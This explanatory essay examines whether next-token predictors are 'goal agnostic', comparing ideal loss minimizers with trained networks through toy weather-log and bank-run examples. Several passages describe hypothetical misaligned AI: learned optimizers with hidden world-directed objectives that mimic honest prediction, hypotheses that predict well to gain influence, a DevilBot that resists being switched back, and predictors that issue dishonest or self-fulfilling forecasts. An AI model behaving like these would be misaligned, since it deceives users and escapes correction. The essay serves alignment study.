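# Goal agnosticism in prediction-trained networks: the ideal loss minimizer and the network that training produces

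## Next-token training and the claim of goal agnosticism

Goal agnosticism is a property that some writers on AI safety attribute to systems that learn only to predict data. A goal-agnostic system has no standing preferences about how the outside world should turn out, even if it can write in the voice of people who have strong ones. The main candidates are base models, which are language models trained only for prediction. Developers turn base models into commercial chat assistants by training them further to follow instructions. If base models are goal-agnostic, and remain so as they grow more capable, then one traditional worry about powerful AI, that it will pursue some goal of its own against its makers, does not apply to them by default.

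### How a base model learns

Developers first cut a large body of text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The network takes the tokens so far, known as the context, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large model. At the start of training the weights are random, so the probabilities are useless.

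Training scores each prediction against the token that actually came next. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The next-token loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of these costs:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ ln p_θ(next token | context)

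Here θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the T tokens that the network has to predict. Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained network gave these (invented) probabilities:

| Context | Token that came next | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | began | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The kettle began | to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
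| The kettle began to | whistle | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The average loss is 2.76. Most of it comes from "kettle", and no predictor could reduce that part much, because thousands of words can follow "The". The lowest possible loss on real text is therefore well above zero.

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the network gave "whistle" a probability of 0.40 and "boil" 0.35 at the last position, and the word that appeared was "whistle". With the standard output layer, the push on each token's raw score equals the difference between its probability and the actual result, which is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for the others. The score for "whistle" therefore goes up in proportion to 0.60, and the score for "boil" goes down in proportion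 to 0.35. In sentences where the kettle boils, the score for "boil" goes up and the score for "whistle" goes down. Training repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

Two details of the procedure matter for the argument about goals. First, the network's guesses never enter the training text. Whatever it predicted after "began to", the next context contains "whistle". Second, training scores every prediction immediately, a point the forum writer porby stresses in *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system is trained on rewards for what it does, and the reward may arrive only after many actions.

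A separate loop generates text. Someone supplies a context, a program draws a token from the network's probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer context. This loop produces dialogues, stories and plans.

### The definition and its two conditions

The name "goal agnosticism" comes from porby, whose *FAQ* (2023) on the subject appeared in October of that year. It sets two conditions.

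The first is that no correct description of the system gives it unconditional preferences about states of the external world. The best description is an agent whose utility function has positive terms only for the conditional mapping of input to output. "Agent" here has von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense of something whose choices are consistent enough that one can treat them as maximizing the expected value of a utility function. If a predictor can be said to value anything, it values only giving the right probabilities for the context at hand. It already has complete control over its own output, so it has nothing to gain by acting on the world.

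The second condition is that a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimizing process with preferences about the world that it will not let people correct. In the *FAQ*, porby compares this probability to the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length scramble that nobody knows how to reverse. A probability of 0.1% would not count as negligible.

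Two imaginary machines show why the condition on preferences is not enough by itself. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to output sequences that lead to the worst possible outcomes. A box contains both, with a switch that selects which one runs. The box has no unconditional preferences about the world, because no preference holds in both switch positions. Turning it on is not dangerous in itself, but one of the two settings is catastrophic, and porby notes that DevilBot probably wouldn't let anyone switch it back. The condition on chance excludes the box because choosing the setting at random would run DevilBot half the time.

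In this analogy, a language model is a box whose switch has vastly more positions, and the context sets the position. The training text may well contain enough information to specify a DevilBot, but porby thinks that blind sampling would essentially never find it. As an illustration rather than an estimate, porby imagines a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot. To count, the output would have to actually operate as a DevilBot, which is a much narrower target than text *about* one.

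Users choose contexts deliberately, and porby concedes that the definition does not require dangerous settings to be hard to find on purpose. Elsewhere in the *FAQ*, porby rates the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons because of misuse. Goal agnosticism is therefore a fairly modest claim about what a system does by default, not a claim that the system is safe.

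Porby's replies to readers explain "unconditional" more helpfully than the definition does. Someone who mildly dislikes bread but loves garlic might choose garlic bread. A stronger preference outweighs the dislike of bread, but the dislike is still there and would count as unconditional. A system that usually suppressed a wish about the world would fail the test for the same reason. Being able to fit *some* utility function over inputs and outputs to a system's behaviour is not enough for it to pass, since one can always do that, even for a human. A system passes only if a description in terms of unconditional preferences about the world does not fit it.

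### The model and the characters it simulates

A base model given the record of a chess game between strong players will continue it with strong moves. These moves appear goal-directed, but porby attributes the goal to the simulated player whose moves the model is predicting, not to the model itself. Given a beginner's game, the same model will predict a beginner's blunders.

The same distinction applies to instrumental behaviour, meaning action taken because it helps bring about something else later. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby distinguishes instrumental behaviour in the trajectory, which is the run of generated text, from instrumental behaviour by the model. A character in a story may flatter a guard in order to steal his keys, and a good predictor of stories has to produce this kind of behaviour in the trajectory. The model itself would be behaving instrumentally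 if it shifted its probabilities away from what the context supports in order to bring something about, for instance by favouring a slightly wrong word now because it makes later words easier to predict. Instrumental behaviour in the trajectory, porby argues, does not show that the model values what its characters value.

Whether a system is goal agnostic then depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat with a free dial is trivially goal agnostic, but one with its dial fixed at 72 degrees is not. porby accepts the parallel that a base model may be goal agnostic while the same model, held to one character by its context, is not. Training data can have the same effect. In the *FAQ*, porby says that a predictor that learned to predict one particular human perfectly under all conditions would not be goal agnostic, since humans have unconditional preferences about the world. The claim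 is therefore about prediction over a very broad range of text, since prediction alone does not make a system goal agnostic.

One objection is that a dangerous character does the same damage whether or not the model behind it wants anything. porby accepts this for cases where someone conditions the model to match a dangerous agent, but argues that the two kinds of system differ in all other cases, because an optimizer with a goal about the world pursues it from the start, while a predictor has to be steered towards it. One commenter on the *FAQ* was not fully reassured, and described a system without goals that causes vast, irreversible changes that no part of it would have endorsed, because nothing in it was taking care to avoid them. porby classifies this as accidental misuse by humans, which seems fair but doesn't reduce the danger.

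### From "Simulators" to the ideal predictor

The distinction between model and character predates porby. Early writers on AI alignment, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, had no capable systems to examine and theorized about how an AI might be motivated. One option they considered, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, was the agent, an AI that pursues a built-in goal without further human intervention. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that GPT-like models fit this picture badly. Janus proposed that such a network is more like a law of physics, and that its characters, which janus called simulacra, are like the things that move according to the law. The essay limits this claim to GPT "insofar as it is inner-aligned".

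porby's own earlier term was "ideal predictor". *Using predictors in corrigible systems* was a contest entry on corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. It asks the reader to suppose a strongly capable predictor "that has no goals extending beyond immediate next token prediction" and whose probabilities never deviate systematically from well-calibrated ones (what it rates at 30% happens 30% of the time). The absence of further goals is part of what porby supposes. That is perfectly reasonable in a description of something worth building, but it means that the post cannot serve as evidence that training builds it. porby later explained to a reader of the *FAQ* that "goal agnosticism" was the better term partly because specifying what "ideal" meant would require specifying goal agnosticism anyway. "Ideal" has other senses, some of which mention only the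 loss and say nothing of goals.

### Learned optimizers and inner alignment

janus's condition refers to a vocabulary that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective which the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but searches for nothing, so it is not an optimizer; the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is one, because it searches through possible weights. If the network that gradient descent finds also runs a search of this kind, the network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and its objective is whatever happened to do well in training. Nobody wrote that objective down, and it need not be the one that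 the developers trained on. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record looks the same either way until someone paints the doors blue. Inner alignment is agreement between the learned optimizer's objective and the training objective.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, and say explicitly that input-output behaviour does not settle whether a system is one. porby defines goal agnosticism by which description best fits a system's behaviour, and told one reader that the definition places no requirement on how the system achieves it. A network could therefore contain a learned optimizer and still be goal agnostic. In fact, porby thinks that strong predictors almost certainly run optimization processes internally as part of prediction. The problem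 would be a learned optimizer that had an objective about the outside world and whose outputs resembled honest prediction in every context that anyone had checked.

"Predictors have no goals" can thus refer to the ideal predictor, which is the function that assigns probabilities to contexts with the lowest possible loss, or to the trained network, whose weights gradient descent found by starting from random numbers and working through a finite amount of text. An argument about the ideal predictor can rest on the loss and the data alone. Extending it to the trained network also requires assuming that training gets close to the ideal predictor, and that a network with nearly the lowest average loss behaves like the ideal predictor in the contexts that matter, including ones absent from the training text. The imaginary questioner in the *FAQ* raises this problem, saying that porby has described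 a predictor that learned the right thing and asking why a network would learn that. porby agrees that a model's internal values need not mirror its loss function, and answers with an argument about how gradient descent behaves under this particular loss. That argument is a claim about training, so it could be false even if everything said about the ideal predictor is true.

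## What "ideal loss minimizer" can mean

At least four functions could be called the ideal predictor. They can agree closely on text like the training data and still give quite different outputs on an unusual prompt, so anyone who argues that predictors have no goals needs to specify which function they mean.

### Entropy and divergence

Write P(y|x) for the probability that token y follows context x in the data, and q(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to it. The model's expected cost in context x is −Σ P(y|x) ln q(y|x), where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ P(y|x) ln P(y|x) splits this cost into two parts:

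−Σ P ln q = −Σ P ln P + Σ P ln(P/q)

The part without q is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the data are in that context. No model can change it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which measures the extra cost of using the wrong probabilities. Averaging over contexts, each weighted by the probability P(x) that it occurs, gives:

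expected loss = Σ P(x) · entropy(x) + Σ P(x) · KL(x)

The divergence is never negative. For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = q/P gives −KL = Σ P ln(q/P) ≤ Σ q − Σ P ≤ 0, with equality only if q and P match on every token. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy of the data, and a predictor reaches it by reproducing the true conditional distribution. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity and calls this minimizer the Bayes-optimal predictor.

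A context that never occurs has weight P(x) = 0, so the model's output there doesn't affect the loss. The minimizer is therefore unique only on the support, meaning the contexts with non-zero probability in the data, and its outputs elsewhere can be anything.

The ideal also depends on how much text the model can see. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) defines a separate ideal for each context length, namely the true distribution of the next token given only the visible tokens. A shorter window usually raises the lowest achievable loss because the model has less information to predict from.

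### Five predictors for one weather log

In a simple example, a language has two tokens, "wet" and "dry". Each line of a weather log names a station and then gives one of these tokens, so the station is the only context. Three quarters of the lines come from the coast, where 80% of days are wet, and the rest come from the hills, where 40% are. A third station, on an island, is on the official list but never appears in the log. The training sample has eight lines: five wet days and one dry day on the coast, and two dry days in the hills.

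The table gives, for each of five predictors, the probability it assigns to "wet" and its expected loss on new lines from the log. All the numbers are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Predictor | Coast | Hills | Island | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional distribution | 0.80 | 0.40 | undefined | 0.544 |
| Minimizer on the eight-line sample | 0.83 | 0 | anything | infinite |
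| Best function of a one-number architecture | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| Bayesian mixture | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.545 |
| Trained network | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.554 |

The true conditional distribution is undefined for the island. Rain may well have a definite frequency there, but the log doesn't contain it.

The minimizer on the sample matches the sample's frequencies. Its average loss on the eight training lines is 0.34, which is lower than the true distribution's 0.47 on the same lines and even lower than the entropy of the data. But its loss on the first wet day in the hills is infinite, because it assigns that outcome probability 0. The problem is worse with ordinary text. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so the sample minimizer memorizes the training text, assigning probability 1 to whichever token happened to follow.

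The one-number architecture cannot use station names, so it gives the same probability for every station. Its loss is lowest at 0.70, the overall share of wet days. If three quarters of the lines came from the hills instead, the best value would fall to 0.50, even though the true distribution for each station would be unchanged. The architecture also gives a probability for the island, but only because it gives the same one everywhere.

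A Bayesian mixture starts with several hypotheses and a prior weight for each, then shifts weight towards those that predicted the data well. Suppose the first hypothesis is that seaside stations are wet (0.8 on the coast, 0.4 in the hills, 0.8 on the island), the second is that the coast is an exception (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), and the third puts every station at 0.5. With equal prior weights, the seaside and exception hypotheses have weights of 0.46 each after the eight lines, and the third has 0.08. More reports would push the third weight to zero and bring the mixture's answers for the coast and hills to 0.80 and 0.40. They would never change the relative weights of the first two hypotheses, because those two give the same probability to every possible log. The island's value would settle at 0.60, or at 0.70 if the prior had favoured the seaside hypothesis by three to one.

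Mixtures are attractive because their loss has a guaranteed bound. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) gives the standard one, which is that the total loss of a mixture of m hypotheses exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most log₂ m bits. With equal weights, this follows because the mixture gives any sequence at least 1/m of the probability that the best hypothesis gives it. For the weather log the bound is 1.6 bits, however long the log grows. But the bound applies only to tokens that appear, so it guarantees nothing about the island.

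The true conditional distribution of real text is itself partly Bayesian, so it is easy to confuse with the predictions of a Bayesian learner. A predictor of internet text has to infer from the context who is probably writing, and it ideally weights each kind of writer by its actual frequency in the data. A Bayesian learner also has a prior over hypotheses about the data as a whole, which still affects its predictions where the data don't settle them.

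### The trained network beside them

The trained network in the table has one weight for each station and one that all stations share. It adds the shared weight to the station's weight and converts the sum into a probability. It could express the true distribution exactly, so its error does not come from limited capacity. All the weights started at zero, and gradient descent took ten steps of size 1, each using all eight lines.

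The network's answer for the hills is much better than the sample minimizer's because training stopped early. With more steps, the coast would approach 0.83 and the hills zero. The island's probability would also slowly fall towards zero, even though nobody reported from there, because the reports from the hills lower the shared weight. The island's own weight never changes. If it had started at 1 instead of zero, the network would give the island 0.75 instead of 0.52, with the same loss on every possible log.

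*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) studies which of the many possible minimizers gradient descent selects in linear models, of which this network is a tiny example. Under certain conditions on the training data, gradient descent sets the difference in score between two tokens that have both followed a context to the logarithm of their odds. On the coast, with five wet days to one dry, that difference is ln 5. The result doesn't carry over directly to real language models, because they learn the numerical representation of each context, which the paper keeps fixed.

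Researchers who study large models make similar distinctions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which measured how loss falls as models and datasets grow, separates the true conditional distribution from the best function that a transformer with N parameters can express. It separates both from the function that one pass over D tokens produces. Its fitted curve has a term for each:

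L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E estimates the entropy of natural text, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. According to *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), classical upper bounds on these errors inspired the formula. It is a curve fitted to measurements, not an exact identity like the one involving KL divergence. The last term combines the error from having too little data with the error from failing to minimize the loss on that data. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) treats them separately, because optimization need not end at the minimizer on the sample. In the weather log, that gap is the difference between 0.28 and 0 for the hills.

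### Properties that hold "at optimum"

Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* uses an ideal of this kind to define outer alignment. An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are trying to do what people want. A property that holds in this limit is said to hold at optimum. The definition separates faults in the objective from faults in the training. If even a perfect optimizer of the objective would be dangerous, better training won't help.

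A footnote defines the limit as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. One commenter objected that a model encounters only finitely many data points, so memorizing the answers would qualify, and suggested "could ever encounter" instead. Hubinger replied that this was stronger than he needed and harder to define, and that he meant every input the model is actually given at any point. That includes questions users ask after training. If someone asks about the island, the definition requires the optimal answer, but neither the log nor the loss determines what that answer is.

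Lukas Finnveden applies the definition to prediction in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. He responds to the view that optimal prediction means Bayesian inference from a universal prior, a mixture over all the computer programs that might have produced the data. Some of those programs could contain agents that predict well for a while to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. If so, ideal prediction would be dangerous. Finnveden answers that different universal priors give different predictions, so they cannot all be perfect. A model that answers every question correctly cannot change its answers to work against its users without getting one wrong.

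The disagreement is largely about which ideal is meant. A Bayesian mixture can contain a hypothesis that is perfect for the coast and hills but disastrous for the island, while a true conditional distribution that somehow covered the island too could not. Finnveden classes this danger as an inner alignment problem, since a bad hypothesis can do well on all the training and validation data and fail only in use. He also makes an exception for predictions that influence what they predict, which bears on whether the ideal predictor itself has goals.

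His argument depends on a true distribution that extends beyond the data, which he admits is hard to define. The text used to train GPT-3, an early large language model, is tiny compared with the range of possible prompts. One option is to condition a universal prior on the training text, but this brings back the dangerous programs. Another is to ask how humans would generalize if they became very good at predicting the text, but this doesn't help much with models far beyond human ability.

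Finnveden prefers to imagine history running again from some past date with different quantum randomness. He keeps only the histories in which someone trains the same model on the same data, and takes the text that researchers in those histories held back for testing. He concedes this is contrived. A prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge, might appear only in some very strange histories.

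One commenter on the post argued that "prediction" is not a well-defined target until someone specifies a prior. That seems right outside the support, but it is too strong on the support, at least when there is plenty of data and the prior doesn't rule out the truth, because the choice of prior matters less as the data grows.

*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* contains a short proof with a similar gap. If training produces a system that behaves badly, either the system is optimal and the objective was at fault, or it is not optimal and the optimizer fell short. So if the objective is outer aligned, every inner alignment failure comes from imperfect optimization. The proof is valid, but it defines "optimal" by an average over the training distribution. By that standard, a predictor that is perfect on the coast and in the hills but malicious on the island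 is optimal, so next-token prediction is not outer aligned. The optimizer is at fault for the predictor's behavior on the island only if the island counts as part of the data.

### Four usages of "loss"

Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* draws on an earlier post in which he identified four usages of "loss". One is mathematical loss, the formula applied to an idealized dataset, and the KL derivation concerns only this usage. Another is physical loss, the computation a machine performs during training. For the weather log, the machine compares eight probabilities with eight outcomes and adjusts the weights, and it does this ten times.

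People also say that a loss function "represents" a goal. Turner would drop this usage, because loss functions don't encode goals without further interpretation. Finally, people speak of an agent that cares about achieving low loss. Turner asks them to specify what the agent wants. It might want a small number in the part of memory that stores the loss, or it might want its predictions to match what happens.

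The true conditional distribution minimizes the loss in the sense that the loss formula has its lowest value there, just as a ball at the bottom of a bowl minimizes its height. The derivation doesn't describe an agent that cares about its score on the weather log, which might try bribing the observer in the hills. Whether the ideal predictor has goals in some other sense is a separate question. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who argues that GPT-3 bears little resemblance to an agent that wants low loss, since a user can easily prompt it to pick hard examples for its own future training, which would increase its prediction error.

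### Arguments for and against reasoning from the optimum

Reasoning from the optimum doesn't require knowing the architecture, step size or starting weights, because the KL derivation holds for any of them. It also gives a reasonable first guess about how a large network behaves in common contexts, because training can reduce the loss wherever the network's probabilities differ systematically from the data's.

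Turner reports that Rohin Shah compares describing training as loss minimization to Newtonian mechanics, and describing it update by update to quantum mechanics. The second description is more accurate but harder to use. Turner accepts the first for a task like chess, which has an exact rule for who won. He also doubts that anyone will develop, in time, a precise theory of what a given architecture and dataset produce, which is a significant concession to people who prefer to start from the optimum.

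He complains that researchers forget they are using a shortcut. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. The loss supplies a series of updates, calculated from the data that actually turn up, and the important questions are which computations these updates build and how those computations behave in new situations. He quotes Richard Ngo's advice to be "less concerned about what the extreme optima of our objective functions look like", and warns against confusing asymptotic limits with finite-time results. The island illustrates his point, because the loss is identical whether the network gives it 0.52 or 0.75, and only the starting weights explain the difference.

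Turner also questions the idea of unlimited data. In reinforcement learning, a system's choices affect what it learns from next, just as a person who decides to avoid dentists gets no experience of the dentist's office. It is therefore unclear what infinite data would contain, or in what proportions. This objection is weaker against next-token training, where the model's predictions don't change the training text. Proportions still matter for a network too limited to fit every context, as they did for the one-number architecture.

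Some theoretical work distinguishes the optimum from the trained network. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about how models encode states of the world, assuming that each encoding is paired with the best possible decoder. The paper says that the theorem does not describe gradient descent on a transformer's weights, and it leaves open how far a real transformer falls short of that decoder.

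## Whether the ideal predictor itself has no goals

porby's argument that an ideal predictor has no goals of its own applies most directly to the true conditional distribution of the training data. Pieced together from *Using predictors in corrigible systems* and the *FAQ*, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An ideal predictor's probabilities never differ systematically from the correct ones.
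2. A predictor that used its output to pursue anything beyond the current prediction would have to shift some of its probabilities away from the correct ones.
3. Therefore an ideal predictor pursues nothing beyond the current prediction.

The argument is valid, and for the true conditional distribution the first premise holds by definition. The second needs more checking.

Suppose that in a collection of stories a certain sentence continues with "and" 60% of the time and with "but" 40% of the time. After "and" the next word is always the same, while after "but" two words are equally likely. A predictor with the goal of making later words easier to predict might raise the probability of "and" to 0.65. By the KL formula, this adds 0.6 ln(0.6/0.65) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.35) to its expected loss, or about 0.005 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The change doesn't make later words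 easier to predict, because the stories already exist and 40% of them continue with "but" whatever the predictor outputs. The total loss is a sum with one term per context, and each term depends only on the output in that context, so the total is lowest when the loss in each context is minimized separately.

The argument that the ideal predictor has no goals rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail: there is exactly one correct output in each context, the stories are fixed, and correct probabilities don't themselves serve a goal.

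### The coherence claim

porby adds a second argument, which answers a traditional worry about powerful AI. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money by trading in circles, so one might expect a capable system to iron out its inconsistencies and end up with a single goal about the world. A predictor looks like a candidate for this. It writes as a miser in one context and as a spendthrift in the next.

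porby replies that the inconsistency is only apparent, because the predictor's utility function covers its outputs given its inputs and nothing else. One way to write such a function is

U(x, q) = Σ P(y|x) ln q(y|x)

where x is the context and q is the output. It is highest when q equals P, so the ideal predictor already has the maximum in every context. According to *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, there is "no greater coherence for the predictor to achieve".

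In *One path to coherence*, porby applies the same idea to an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function over A, B and C fits these preferences, but a utility function over outputs given inputs does, because it can assign high utility to paying for A when holding B, for B when holding C, and for C when holding A. Under this description the agent gets what it wants at every step, although it still loses money each time it completes the cycle.

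That example shows that a system can count as coherent without changing its behaviour, but also that this kind of coherence requires little. Some function of inputs and outputs fits a committed thief equally well, which is why porby's definition requires more than the existence of such a function. The coherence claim therefore removes one reason to expect an ideal predictor to become an agent with goals, but it is not evidence that the predictor had no goals to begin with.

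*One path to coherence* also concedes that outside pressure could favour systems with goals. Agents that hold on to resources tend to outlast those that don't, and someone could wrap a perfectly goal-agnostic predictor in a larger program that competes for resources. This pressure doesn't change the predictor, but it affects which systems end up in control.

### Data from one person, or from people who agree

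Suppose all the training text comes from one campaigner who wants a dam built, and covers every situation she might face. The exact predictor gives each of her possible next words its true probability, so its KL divergence from the data is zero. If someone connects it to an email account and adds real replies to its context, it will write emails that promote the dam at every opportunity, without shifting any probabilities. The second premise fails here because the argument uses "bias" to mean a departure from the data, and output without that bias can still push the world in one direction.

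porby grants this case. As the *FAQ* puts it, a predictor of one chess-playing agent and the agent itself could fit the same utility function, preferences about the world included. porby's answer is to broaden the data. Add a Go player, then every game at every level of skill, then all other human writing, then computer programs and measurements from physical experiments. Each addition leaves fewer preferences that all the sources share. If half the text came from an opponent of the dam, the exact predictor would argue for the dam in her contexts and against it in his, and where a context fitted both writers equally well it would give them even odds. No single preference about the dam would describe its behaviour. (Whether gradient descent really keeps the two writers' aims apart is a question about training.)

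The number of sources matters less than what they have in common. A predictor trained on a million people campaigning for the same dam would be no closer to goal agnostic than one trained on a single campaigner. porby considers a predictor trained on all humans and accepts that any aims they all shared would make it not strictly goal agnostic, but is "pretty fine with" that because every human would endorse those aims. This concession is larger than it sounds, since most people who write want to stay alive and want readers to believe them. A predictor trained only on human text might therefore have a few preferences that hold in nearly every context. Including instrument logs in the training data helps, because predicting a thermometer reading exactly doesn't promote any aim.

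The data also determine whether the ideal predictor meets porby's other condition, that a random sample of behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimizer. The probability of a whole text is the product of the predictor's probabilities for each token, so the texts it generates from an empty context have the same distribution as the texts in the data. If 0.1% of the documents in the data were the work of a dangerous optimizer, 0.1% of the generated texts would be too, and porby doesn't consider that negligible.

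### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The stories in the earlier example were fixed. Now suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast q of the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it. If q is below 0.5, they stay calm and the true probability of a run is 0.05. Otherwise they worry, and it is 0.70. Two forecasts, 0.05 and 0.70, are accurate once published. The first has a lower expected loss (0.199 nats, compared with 0.611) because a 5% risk is easier to predict than a 70% risk.

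The ideal predictor's forecast here depends on how people score it. If they score each forecast against the outcome that follows its publication, a forecast of 0.05 gives the lowest loss. The table shows the same calculation for this bank and three variants, using invented numbers.

| True probability if q is below 0.5 | True probability if q is 0.5 or more | Accurate forecasts | Expected losses | Forecast with the lowest loss |
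|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 and 0.70 | 0.199 and 0.611 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 and 0.95 | 0.611 and 0.199 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.199 and 0.199 | either |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | none | – | 0.50 |

The minimizer's choice happens to be good for the first bank, but at the second it causes a run that another accurate forecast would probably have avoided. Both choices follow from the same preference for outcomes that are easy to predict, which the minimizer has in every context where its forecasts affect the outcome. Because this preference about the outside world is unconditional, a predictor that is ideal in this sense isn't goal agnostic.

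Lukas Finnveden describes an extreme version in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. A model that predicts the future might minimize its loss with predictions that lead people to make the world as predictable as possible, and a world where everyone is dead is quite predictable. He cites Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", whose characters discuss whether a prediction machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies.

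#### Fitting to fixed records

A predictor fitted to fixed records has no such incentive. Suppose the records cover many banks like the first one, and someone else made the forecasts, 90% of which were below 0.5. The share of banks that had runs is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.115. If the records leave out the forecasts, the best-fitting forecast is 0.115. Publishing this number makes the true probability of a run 0.05, so the forecast is wrong. It is wrong because training never compared the predictor's forecasts with outcomes they had influenced, not because the predictor favours any outcome.

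The newspaper could then collect new records under the published forecast of 0.115 and fit the predictor again. It would get 0.05, and further rounds would change nothing. If 90% of the original forecasts had instead been high, the first fit would have been 0.635 and later rounds would have settled at 0.70, even though 0.05 has a much lower loss. The final forecast therefore depends on the starting records. The same loop can arise for language models when one model's output ends up in the next model's training data.

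#### When the lowest loss is dishonest

Replacing the step in these examples with a gradual response reveals another problem. Suppose the true probability of a run is 0.15 plus half the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is then 0.30, which has an expected loss of 0.611. Publishing 0.10 makes the true probability 0.20 and lowers the expected loss to 0.545. The predictor with the lowest loss would therefore report half the true risk, so even the first premise of the no-bias argument fails for it.

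In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when forecasts influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate. A scoring rule, such as log loss, is strictly proper if only the true distribution gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, there are cases with exactly one accurate forecast where a different forecast scores better. If the forecast's influence is a smooth function drawn at random, then under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly at the edges where some outcome has probability 0. The step-function bank is an exception because a slightly different forecast near 0.05 doesn't change what depositors do.

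They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using a quadratic score and random linear influences. In the 948 cases that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, which is not tiny, though these are toy cases.

A better scoring rule doesn't really solve the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and they still favour either the highest or the lowest accurate forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule makes the error arbitrarily small. Holding the outcomes fixed while choosing the forecast, as in the repeated fitting above, does work. Under suitable conditions it leads to accurate forecasts, and it doesn't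 select among them for any purpose.

#### Forecasts that cannot be right

No forecast for the last bank in the table would be accurate. Perhaps a regulator steps in to prevent the run whenever the forecast reaches 0.5, but lets it happen if the forecast is lower. Publishing 0.50 gives the lowest loss, even though it makes the true probability of a run 0.05.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, discuss a similar case in which a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing that prevents those cases. They propose conditional forecasts, such as "0.70 if the regulator stays out, 0.05 if the regulator steps in" for the bank, which is correct whatever the newspaper publishes. They prove that if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly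 when the condition accounts for every route by which the forecast affects the outcome.

Ordinary scoring rules can still reward dishonest conditional forecasts, because a false claim about one option can influence which option people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses this by having two or more predictors compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game. The paper proves that predictors in such a game have no incentive to influence the choice, and that only zero-sum competition achieves this. Models trained this way in a toy environment didn't start steering choices even where the environment rewarded it.

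#### Ties and porby's extra condition

For the third bank, both outputs have a loss of 0.199. A predictor that always published 0.95 in such cases would be accurate, have the lowest possible loss, and reliably cause bank runs. The second premise fails because there are two correct outputs, and a predictor can choose either one without being biased.

porby knew about this gap. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* assumes from the start that the ideal predictor never uses such freedom for a purpose, and names self-fulfilling prophecies as an example. *One path to coherence* tries to say what the predictor should do instead. Its output should be "minimally collapsed", meaning roughly the distribution that it would give if it knew that some prediction would affect the outcome but didn't know that the prediction was its own. It would have to consider the whole range of predictors that might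 be making the forecast. A commenter suggested choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, the most spread-out one that fits the conditions. porby answered that this wouldn't be enough, because a predictor that knows the forecast is its own could still settle on whichever answer it liked.

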